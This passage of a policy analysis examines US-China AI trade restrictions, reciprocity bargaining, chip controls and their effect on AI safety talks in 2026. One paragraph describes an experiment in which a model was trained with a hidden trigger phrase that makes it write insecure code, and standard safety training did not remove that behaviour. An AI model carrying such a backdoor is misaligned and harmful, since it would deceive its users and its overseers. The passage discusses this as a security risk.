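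These findings are discouraging for an American campaign to open China's AI market. China's filing system is a domestic regulation, which puts it among the harder cases, and Chinese exports to the United States came to less than 3 percent of China's output in 2024. The United States did better against countries with which it had large trade deficits, which favours the campaign. But the deficit averaged 15 billion dollars in the successful cases and 4 billion in the failures, and the deficit with China is now so much larger that the old data are a poor guide to its effect.

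Threatening China with trade retaliation has worked before. In October 1991 the United States opened a case about Chinese import quotas, licences and unpublished rules, and threatened to retaliate against about $2 billion of trade. China signed an agreement a year later and largely met its deadlines for removing specific barriers, but Elliott and Richardson noted problems with how the agreement was carried out and counted the case as a partial success. Most of those barriers affected goods at the border, and none of them protected the Communist Party's control of what people read.

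The two successes in twelve cases of retaliation do not prove that retaliation backfires. A government that is willing to give way usually does so when it is threatened, so sanctions tend to fall on governments that have already decided to hold out. *Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism* (Benavente, 2010) makes this argument and examines a larger set of 117 cases. Disputes taken to GATT or the WTO had a higher success rate, but countries were more likely to settle early in the process than after a ruling. One explanation is that governments settle because they fear an unfavourable ruling. That fear is weaker now that the loser can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

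The count also leaves out countries that changed their policies to avoid a case and complaints that American officials never brought because they expected to lose. Elliott and Richardson could not tell whether these omissions make Section 301 look better or worse than it was.

### Europe's exclusion of Chinese medical devices

A more recent test began in April 2024, when the European Commission opened the first investigation under the International Procurement Instrument, the EU's reciprocity law for public purchasing. The Commission concluded that 87 percent of China's public purchasing of medical devices discriminated against devices made in the EU (De La Feld, 2025, *EU bans masks, prostheses, and medical devices from China*). It raised the matter repeatedly, but China offered no specific commitments (Lithuania's Public Procurement Office, 2025).

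Since 30 June 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1197* (2025) has barred Chinese companies from bidding for medical device contracts worth 5 million euros or more and limited Chinese products to half the value of anyone else's winning bid. An exception applies where no other supplier exists. The Commission said it wanted to give China a reason to stop discriminating, according to CDE Almería's *Commission restricts Chinese participation in medical devices procurement*, a notice from a Spanish documentation centre on the EU. The rules last five years, and the EU may extend them for five more (Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *EU to restrict access for Chinese medical device suppliers to public procurement* (2025)).

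China copied the measure within a week. From 6 July it excluded EU companies from device purchases with budgets above 45 million yuan (about 6.3 million dollars) and limited European products to half of any contract won by another supplier, with a similar exception for devices that only the EU can supply (China Daily (2025)). Because China exempted European-owned companies operating there, European manufacturers that wanted to keep their Chinese customers had a new reason to move production to China, which the Commission presumably did not want.

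Fifteen months later the two sides were still "deadlocked", according to China Economic Review's *China, EU deadlocked on medical devices, hybrid cars* (2026). Ministers met in Beijing on 8 and 9 October 2026 and issued a 16-point statement covering market access among other subjects, according to Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026) afterwards described the barriers on medical devices as "reconsidered". The ministers plan to meet again in March 2027, so the measure may yet produce a bargain.

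The EU may be weakening its own offer. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would let public buyers reject bids from countries, including China, that have no procurement agreement with the EU (Tao and Ma (2026), in *EU’s procurement act reportedly targets China*). If the European Parliament and the member states approve it, European buyers could reject Chinese companies' bids for other contracts even if China opened its hospitals to European devices.

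The device measure had advantages that an American ban on Chinese AI would lack. It followed an investigation, covered a single sector and named a condition that China could meet without political risk, but China's first response was still to retaliate.

### Why AI is harder to bargain over

China keeps out foreign medical devices mainly to help its own manufacturers. Its filing system for chatbots also protects Chinese companies, but it lets the authorities decide what a chatbot may tell the public about the Party, Taiwan or the 1989 killings as well. To persuade Beijing to open its chatbot market, the United States would have to offer market access that Beijing values more than that control.

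The offer is also worth less than it seems. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites estimates that Chinese models cost on average one-sixth as much per token (the small unit of text by which suppliers charge) as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many American users pay the Chinese developers nothing, because they download the weights. Chinese companies would lose influence without these customers, but not much revenue.

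Beijing has shown it will accept a worse service for years while a domestic company catches up. In the early 2000s it refused licences to Visa and Mastercard while UnionPay, the Chinese card network, was still far behind them. China lost the WTO case on card payments in 2012 and agreed to open the market, but according to Brookings it licensed Mastercard only in 2020, and the company processed its first domestic payment in 2024. Visa was still waiting in mid-2026. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. An American government seeking access for chatbots would face the same industrial motive and also a political one, censorship, which played no part in the card dispute.

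A partial opening is easier to imagine. Microsoft has run a censored version of its Bing search engine in China for years, and Beijing might approve an American chatbot on similar terms. Washington could call that a success, but American developers would probably earn far less than in a free market. Some might not enter at all, since OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers under their own policies.

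### A break-even example

Suppose Arcadia is thinking of banning Ruritanian AI until Ruritania admits Arcadian chatbots. The numbers here are invented. The ban would cost Arcadian businesses 2 billion dollars a year in higher prices, and Ruritanian retaliation against other Arcadian exports would cost another 1 billion a year. Ruritania decides after one year whether to open its market. If it does, the ban and the retaliation end, and Arcadian developers earn an extra 5 billion a year for the remaining four years of a five-year period.

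In that case Arcadia gains 17 billion dollars, which is 20 billion in profits minus 3 billion in costs during the first year. If Ruritania refuses and Arcadia keeps the ban for all five years, Arcadia loses 15 billion. Let p be the probability that Ruritania opens. The ban pays on average if 17p > 15(1 − p), so p has to exceed 15/32, or about 47 percent.

The answer changes if Arcadia gives up after a year, or if Ruritania admits only censored chatbots, which would earn Arcadian developers 1 billion a year instead of 5 billion.

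| Arcadia's policy | What Ruritania offers if it opens | Result if it opens | Result if it refuses | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban lasts up to five years | Full access | +17 billion | −15 billion | 47 percent |
| Ban ends after one year | Full access | +17 billion | −3 billion | 15 percent |
| Ban lasts up to five years | Censored access | +1 billion | −15 billion | 94 percent |
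| Ban ends after one year | Censored access | +1 billion | −3 billion | 75 percent |

A ban is less likely to succeed if Ruritania expects Arcadia to give up after a year, because Ruritania can wait. A longer ban is more credible but much more expensive.

The calculation also assumes that Ruritania would never open without pressure. If it had a 20 percent chance of opening on the same date anyway, Arcadia could expect 4 billion from doing nothing, and the long ban would leave it better off only if it raised the chance above about 59 percent.

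Section 301 succeeded in 42 percent of the cases about barriers behind the border, below the 47 percent success rate that Arcadia needs for full access. Many of those successes were partial, like the censored opening, for which Arcadia would need to be nearly certain of success. Whatever the average success rate, Ruritania may value censorship more than access to Arcadia's market. If its companies earn 1 billion a year in Arcadia and its government would give up 10 billion to keep control of what its citizens read, a ban on Ruritanian AI will not change its mind. Arcadia would have to threaten much more trade, and would then bear the cost of that too.

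### Protecting companies at home

A ban on Chinese models would send some customers to American developers, at the expense of many American companies that buy AI to build other products. In July 2026, 179 companies signed a letter against restrictions on Chinese models. It cited a survey of founders in the network of one signatory, the start-up investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products, according to an article for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. That figure includes American and European open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. It also comes from opponents of restrictions, and start-ups in that network probably use more AI than most companies do.

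At the one-sixth price ratio, a start-up that spends 10,000 dollars a month on a hosted Chinese model would pay about 60,000 for the same amount of text if it switched to the leading American companies. It could reduce the bill by choosing a smaller American model or an open-weight one. If it had adapted a Chinese model to its own data, it would have to repeat that work and test the result. Its competitors in Europe or Brazil would not have these costs, and the founders' letter called this disadvantage a "tax on intelligence".

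The United States has protected a computing input before. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling memory chips cheaply and promised foreign producers a fifth of its chip market. According to the Cato Institute's history of American protectionism, prices then rose so sharply that the chips added almost 100 dollars to a computer selling for 600 or 700. Computer makers lost about one job for every job the agreement supposedly saved among chip makers, and all but one of the American producers left the main memory market within a decade. Japanese manufacturers kept much of the extra profit. Chinese developers would not gain in this way from a ban on their models, but the companies that buy the input would suffer a similar loss.

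The same history cites a study of 16 American manufacturing industries that received temporary protection between 1950 and 1983. Only one, bicycles, expanded after the protection ended. Most of those industries were struggling with foreign competition when they asked for help, so their results are little evidence of how protection would affect a fast-growing industry. UnionPay is a better precedent for protection, because it became a strong company while shielded from foreign competition. But it began far behind its foreign rivals, whereas the leading American AI developers are ahead of theirs. The precedent fits American developers of open-weight models better, since their Chinese competitors have led.

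In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Jamison (2026) points out that a model with more users gives its developer more data and feedback for improving it. Jamison uses this to argue for exports, but some advocates of protection could use it to argue for keeping American customers on American models. The argument applies mainly to hosted services, since Moonshot gets no data or feedback from a hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers.

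### Denying capability to a rival

A US ban on Chinese models does not deny China access to American AI. Denying that access depends on US export restrictions and on American companies refusing to serve Chinese customers, and neither has been fully effective.

Chinese users can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models from resellers who advertise on the shopping site Taobao, GitHub and Telegram. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented this trade in May 2026. Some resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. They keep prices low by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credits, splitting one subscription among dozens of users, or paying with stolen cards. Some secretly substitute a weaker model. Anthropic's ban has therefore made access less reliable and less private for these customers, but not expensive. The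 controls on the most dangerous models may not fully work either. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, refers to reports that China gained access to Mythos despite the limits on it.

Controls on chips have had more effect, because a factory for advanced chips is much harder to obtain than an account. Brookings, which opposes tighter controls, accepts that a shortage of computing power keeps Chinese models months behind American ones. After Washington cut off Huawei in 2019, the company did not launch a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor until 2023. The cutoff delayed Huawei by about four years, but it also gave China a stronger domestic supplier.

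Beijing now refuses chips that Washington is willing to sell. The Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, but the Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. In December President Trump allowed exports of the more powerful H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold them any. Brookings gives several explanations: Beijing wants its own chip industry to grow, expects Washington to change the rules again, thinks Chinese engineers can work around the shortage, and cares more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model.

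American chips are a weaker bargaining tool for Washington now that Beijing has told Chinese companies not to buy them. The companies still want the chips, and rent them in Malaysia and Singapore. Brookings considers these rentals too small to show real dependence. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access is based on the opposite view. Whether Chinese developers slow down after losing those data centres will show which view is right.

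In the 2026 Guancha.cn interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, Fudan University professor Cai Cuihong argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that chip controls did not stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. Cai adds that Moonshot acknowledges a remaining gap in its technical report. Cai expects pressure to raise costs at first and encourage substitutes later, but warns that badly made substitutes could leave China further behind.

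### What the June letter did to allies and customers

The June 2026 letter that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mostly hurt friendly countries. The models came back within three weeks, but customers had learned that the American government could remove them without notice. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that "You can't rely on something that could be switched off", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics expected buyers to worry about future models from OpenAI and Google too, which he called a big advantage for open models.

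European politicians reacted the same way. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said that Europe could not build on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". CEPA notes that shortly before the letter, the EU had announced a plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models. The letter therefore strengthened an existing policy. At the G7 summit, Lutnick then offered "trusted partners" privileged access, which was a better deal for allies but confirmed that Washington would decide who qualified.

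Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. People made these predictions while the models were off or soon afterwards, so they do not measure what customers bought. In the same week as Khan's remark, the State Department announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration supporting its AI partnership. An official from the United Arab Emirates said it was "too early to tell" what the letter would do to American influence.

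Restrictions would probably drive foreign customers away gradually. A bank in Frankfurt that keeps using Claude, for example, may also test an open-weight model that it can run itself as a backup. Jamison accepts that it makes sense to deny some capabilities to hostile governments, but argues that blocking ordinary foreign customers only sends them to competitors. By the same reasoning, China's draft export controls could send foreign customers back to American suppliers.

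### Reducing exposure to foreign software

The case for restrictions is strongest here, and it differs between hosted services and downloaded weights. A Chinese company that hosts a model receives whatever users type, and Chinese law can require it to hand that data to the state. Removing such services from government devices stops that flow, and officials lose little because they have other models to use. China's Ministry of State Security similarly warns Chinese citizens about resellers of American models, citing poor encryption, stored data and possible backdoors.

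Running the weights locally keeps the data at home but leaves the risk of a hidden flaw, such as a trigger phrase that makes the model write insecure code. Researchers at Anthropic built such a model in an experiment published in 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers who do not know the phrase may never see it. Outsiders can examine published weights, but nobody can yet interpret them well enough to rule out such a flaw. Excluding untested foreign models from power stations or weapons design is therefore reasonable, even if no one has found a flaw in them. The same caution would apply to an American model whose weights anyone could have altered.

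A separate concern is that poorer countries could come to depend on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems, as some did with Huawei's telephone networks. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official who now works for a congressional commission on China, warned that Chinese suppliers often offer these countries both the models and the equipment to run them, free or at much lower cost. An American ban on Chinese models would not prevent this dependence, and would probably leave the United States with fewer engineers who understand the systems its partners use.

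American companies could also come to depend on Chinese releases that Beijing later stops. China's draft export controls make this more plausible. The loss would be less sudden than with a hosted service, because a company keeps any weights it has downloaded and has time to replace them as they gradually become out of date. By that measure, the foreign customers whom the June letter cut off were more exposed to Washington than American users of downloaded Chinese weights are to Beijing.

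### What a ban could reach once the weights are public

A government can block a hosted AI service by ordering internet providers, app stores and payment companies to stop dealing with its supplier. Such orders don't work against downloaded weights, which people can run without a supplier. Copies of Kimi K3 have been on private computers since July 2026, and anyone can make more. To fully enforce a ban, officials would have to inspect the computers of American companies and individuals.

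They would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council article raises the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative that a company in Europe hosts. People would have an incentive to design around any fixed threshold. When the United States raised tariffs on motorcycles with engines of 700 cubic centimetres or more in 1983, Japanese manufacturers responded with engines of 695 to 699. A developer could similarly retrain a Chinese model until it fell just outside the legal definition, or train a new model on the Chinese model's answers.

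Kimi K3's size gives the government some leverage. Even at four bits per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 18 of them to hold the model. Most businesses would rent that capacity from a cloud company, so a rule that forbade American cloud companies to host Kimi K3, or made them liable for its flaws, would affect many of its commercial users. Such a rule would do little to restrict smaller Chinese models that run on a single machine.

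Officials could also require GitHub and Hugging Face to remove Chinese model weights. New users would then have to find the files on foreign websites, which is a minor obstacle for an engineer but a serious one for a company that must satisfy its lawyers and auditors. Cai thinks Washington could exclude Chinese models by raising such risks for companies, without announcing a ban. The Atlantic Council article recommends instead prosecuting particular conduct, such as using fraudulent accounts to copy American models, and letting the government choose what it buys for itself.

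Rules on hosting would mostly change the behaviour of organisations that obey the law. They are therefore a sensible way to protect users by keeping untested models out of hospitals and banks. They would do little against a criminal who wants a model without safeguards, because the criminal can download it abroad and rent chips under a false name.

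## Do access restrictions help or harm the prospects for AI safety agreements?

Rules on hosting can keep untested models out of a country's hospitals, but they don't affect what foreign laboratories build. A government worried about foreign development needs other governments to test their models, report accidents or limit development, which an AI safety agreement would commit them to do. Any agreement covering the most capable models needs the United States and China, which restrict each other's AI more than any other country's. Specialists disagree about whether those restrictions make agreement easier.

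### How restrictions could help

Access restrictions give a government something to offer in safety negotiations. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He bases the idea on Cold War nuclear agreements, according to The Wire China.

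Trading access for a safety agreement works only if the restricted country still wants what it is missing and the restricting country can safely lift the restriction. A security restriction fits the second condition badly. If Washington believes that chip controls keep weapons out of Chinese hands, it should not lift them in return for a promise about testing. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it had in 2024. A reciprocity-based restriction is easier to trade because it is meant to be lifted, but in return for an open market. If the United States banned Chinese chatbots until Beijing admitted ChatGPT, it would be using its leverage to win customers for OpenAI and could not use the same ban to win a promise about safety.

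Restrictions might also deter countries from breaking their promises. No court could punish China for hiding a dangerous accident, but the United States could cut off its chip supply. A government can make this threat only if it has not already cut off everything. The US government used this method on a company in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models but kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its promises.

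A restriction can also be evidence that a government believes its own warnings. Restricting foreign access to domestic AI loses a country sales and goodwill, so officials have little reason to do it unless they are worried. Restricting domestic access to foreign AI is much weaker evidence, because it brings domestic companies customers whether or not the foreign product is dangerous.

Other supporters of restrictions care most about preserving the American lead. In a policy memo that Domino Theory describes, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies on both sides would test less and release sooner, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would help with engaging Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong. Chris McGuire, who worked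 on chip controls in the Biden administration, expects China to use safety talks to extract concessions that would help it catch up. He would tighten the controls and hold only narrow talks at the same time.

### How restrictions could harm

The most common Chinese objection is that safety becomes a pretext for restrictions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange (AI Safety in China newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Researchers at her university see American complaints about distillation as a new round of technology controls (Fudan University). An official who believes safety is a pretext may dismiss genuine warnings too. Industry analyst Paul Triolo makes a similar point from the American side,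 writing in his newsletter that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

Restrictions also reduce what each side can learn about the other's AI. A government that cannot use a foreign model cannot test it, and researchers who fear trouble over foreign contacts stop comparing methods. This makes agreements harder to reach, because a country is unlikely to accept a limit if it cannot tell whether the other side is complying.

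As the American and Chinese AI industries separate, each has less to lose from a dispute. A Chinese company that has rebuilt its systems around Huawei chips no longer cares much whether it can buy Nvidia's. Allies that lose access without warning may also stop relying on the restricting country, build their own models and make their own safety arrangements.

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues combined several of these arguments in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. The report, led by a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher, states that "technology control" has not stopped AI from spreading and is narrowing the room for cooperation. It cites a Brookings article for the first claim and nothing for the second.

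Each mechanism predicts something that an outsider could in principle observe.

| Mechanism | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Something to trade | A government eases or withholds a restriction and gets a safety commitment in return |
| Penalty for breach | Agreements name the restrictions that follow a broken promise |
| Evidence of concern | Warnings carry more weight after a costly outward rule |
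| Longer lead | Talks go better when the American lead grows and worse when it shrinks |
| Safety as pretext | Governments suspend talks, or reject proposals, after new restrictions |
| Less visibility | Fewer tests of foreign models and fewer exchanges between researchers |
| Less to lose | The restricted country stops asking for relief |
| Unreliable partner | Allies make safety arrangements without the restricting country |

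### The Beijing summit in May

The two governments had last held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes part of this mismatch to different views of the talks. Beijing saw them, like earlier climate talks, as one of several ways to stabilise the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington tightened its chip controls again about two weeks later.

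*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. The company shared Mythos with selected organisations, eventually 150 of them in 15 countries, but none in China, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. On 13 May an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of why AI risk had become a global issue. This somewhat supports the idea that withholding a product makes warnings credible. However, a company, not a government, withheld Mythos, and the model's abilities may have impressed Chinese readers more than Anthropic's restraint did.

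The United States and China agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during President Trump's visit to Beijing of 13 to 15 May, although relations had been poor in the preceding weeks. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite imagery that had helped Iran, and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Beijing ordered companies to ignore the American sanctions (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)).

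Washington and Beijing do not seem to have traded concessions on chips for the revival of AI security talks. Chip controls were "notably absent" from the discussions, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about them as its own industry grew, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The new Board of Trade, which handles tariff reductions, deals in "non-sensitive goods", which seem to exclude chips and AI (Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*). Beijing's reduced urgency fits the idea that separate industries have less to lose. But CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing still wanted to forestall new export controls, so Washington kept some leverage from restrictions it had not yet imposed.

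Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited the American lead in AI for the talks, telling CNBC that they would be different if China were ahead, according to Domino Theory. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks.

### The June letter, the G7 and the DeepSeek listing

Bessent's eight weeks ended in mid-July without talks. On 12 June Lutnick's letter cut off foreigners, and in practice everyone, from Anthropic's two newest models. The letter does not seem to have damaged the dialogue with China, since China had no official access to lose. Allies did lose access, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers, had to stop in the middle of a test. Of the harms critics attribute to restrictions, this is the easiest to establish, because nobody has to guess at a government's motives.

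At the G7 summit, governments discussed privileged access for "trusted partners" and an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. Supporters of restrictions could fairly call this a success, since access had become a reward that Washington could grant. Chatham House expected the scheme to make other countries more afraid of falling behind, and argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. It recommended that middle powers use the United Nations dialogue on AI in July to cooperate more with one another, which is roughly what the theory of the unreliable partner predicts. This is only a recommendation, however, and Europeans had sought access to Mythos for weeks before the letter and still wanted it afterwards.

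The administration's decision to hold back the blacklisting of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, which Reuters reported on 17 June, is the year's clearest case of a restriction withheld for diplomatic reasons. It does not show that Washington got a safety commitment in return, because officials had approved the listings in 2025, before the AI dialogue existed, and the administration had a trade truce and rare earth supplies to protect. The restraint also makes American warnings less convincing. According to Stan, a senior State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, and a government that believes this but does not list the company seems to regard the danger as negotiable.

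### Summer quarrels and the September channel

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July narrowed the American lead and started a new round of measures. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. In Shanghai, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which some in Washington saw as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

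Xiao feared that this cycle could undermine the dialogue and asked both governments not to impose sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. She also criticised her own government for publishing no agenda for the talks, which let the United States set most of the terms. She noted that in the same month Xi had devoted one of the four main parts of a speech to AI safety.

The talks continued despite the quarrel. On 19 and 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington, and the two teams discussed AI as part of their economic and trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

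The leaders approved it days later, and each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue" with the same phrase. The next exchange is due "by" November in the US text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Both governments promised "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither text limits development, requires testing or sets a penalty. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

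Neither side publicly gave up an AI restriction in exchange for the channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press account of the summit published by ABC News, lists an extended trade truce, tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American coal and continued work on rare earths, but nothing on chips or models. Kratsios insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

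That remark is a problem for Anthropic and McGuire's argument that a lead would give the United States room to regulate, since the president cited the lead as his reason not to regulate. The timing of the channel does not help the argument much either, because it came two months after Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap. A shrinking lead may have made American officials more eager for an alert system.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

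China published its draft export controls on AI technology on 16 October. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

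A few days before the summit, the Commerce Department announced its rule against Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. The rule did almost exactly what Xiao had asked governments not to do, and took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The meeting went ahead and lasted about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Under one of them, Bessent said the next day, humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In one interview, he both praised the tighter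 chip restrictions and said the pledge had nothing to do with competition. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The pledge extends Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and probably works the same way. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader had made his nuclear policy depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce their policies. Such a pledge needs no bargaining chips and constrains little, because each side is promising what it already intended to do.

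The AI dialogue is harder to assess. As of 17 November, it was still due that month, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. The two leaders were due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

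### What the sequence can show about cause

The year's events count against the strongest claims on both sides. Governments added new restrictions before all three summits, but this did not end the talks. That is informative because Beijing has broken off such talks before. In August 2022 it suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It did not cancel the AI dialogue over the chip rule, so it seems either to consider chip controls a lesser grievance than Taiwan or to value the dialogue more than it used to.

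There is no visible sign that American pressure won concessions from China. Only the American government's public position moved between September and November, when Trump went from reluctance about guardrails to accepting some, and pressure on China cannot explain that change. Xi had already called in July for AI to stay "always under human control".

The sequence of events cannot show what would have happened without the restrictions. The dialogue might have started in July, as Bessent hoped, and produced common testing methods by now. Or Beijing might have taken no interest in talks if it had nothing further to fear from American controls. Each government also had other reasons to meet, including the trade truce, rare earths and the war with Iran, and any of these could explain the summits. Timing is also a poor guide to cause, because officials delay some restrictions and hurry others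 out around summits.

The agreements also contain no penalty, so they offer no evidence on whether the threat of restrictions makes countries keep their promises. A dialogue and a telephone line require so little of each side that they could survive almost any quarrel, whereas an agreement to limit training or admit inspectors might not. Governments justified the main AI measures of 2026 by security or data protection, so the year offers no direct test of a restriction that a government openly bases on reciprocity. If Washington had told Beijing that Chinese models would stay banned until ChatGPT was legal in China, the Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext would have been harder to answer.

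### Technology controls and nuclear treaties

From 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. While these controls were in place, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial ban on nuclear tests (1963), the first limits on strategic missiles and missile defences (1972), further limits on strategic weapons (SALT II, 1979), the ban on intermediate-range missiles (1987) and the START treaty on cutting strategic weapons (1991).

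New restrictions did not reliably disrupt US-Soviet arms control negotiations. In July 1978 President Carter cancelled the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS because of the trials of dissidents, and eleven months later he signed SALT II. In 1987 Congress was furious to learn that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, but President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev still signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. Soviet negotiators did walk out of the talks on that treaty in November 1983, but that was because new American missiles had begun to arrive in Western Europe.

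SALT II also shows how a restriction and a failed agreement can share a cause. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led Carter to restrict sales of grain and advanced technology to the Soviet Union and to ask the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, both in January 1980. The dates alone could wrongly suggest that the trade measures caused the treaty to fail.

The Cold War precedent supports McGuire's view that tight controls and safety talks can coexist. It also weakens the argument that agreements are fragile when countries' industries are separate, because the superpowers traded little and their treaties mostly held. Each side had a stronger reason than trade to keep the treaties, since the other's missiles could destroy it. Whether AI agreements could hold without commercial ties depends on whether governments come to fear an AI disaster nearly as much as they feared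 nuclear war.

The comparison fails because the capabilities of AI models are harder to observe than missiles. American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos, so neither side needed access to the other's factories to count launchers. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what a model inside it can do. To learn that, a government has to test the model or trust the developer's report. Chinese open weights help the United States do such testing, since American scientists could examine Kimi K3 without asking Beijing. China's draft export controls could reduce this access if future releases need licences, and China has no comparable access to the leading American models. Restrictions on access to models are therefore more likely to obstruct an AI agreement than CoCom was to obstruct a missile treaty, while restrictions on chips resemble CoCom more closely.

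CoCom's history also includes an episode like the June letter. In June 1982 Reagan extended American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The allies still cooperated with Washington on security, and Britain, Italy and West Germany accepted the new American missiles the next year. But those governments depended on American protection, whereas a European government that dislikes depending on Claude can turn to Mistral or download a Chinese model.

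### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

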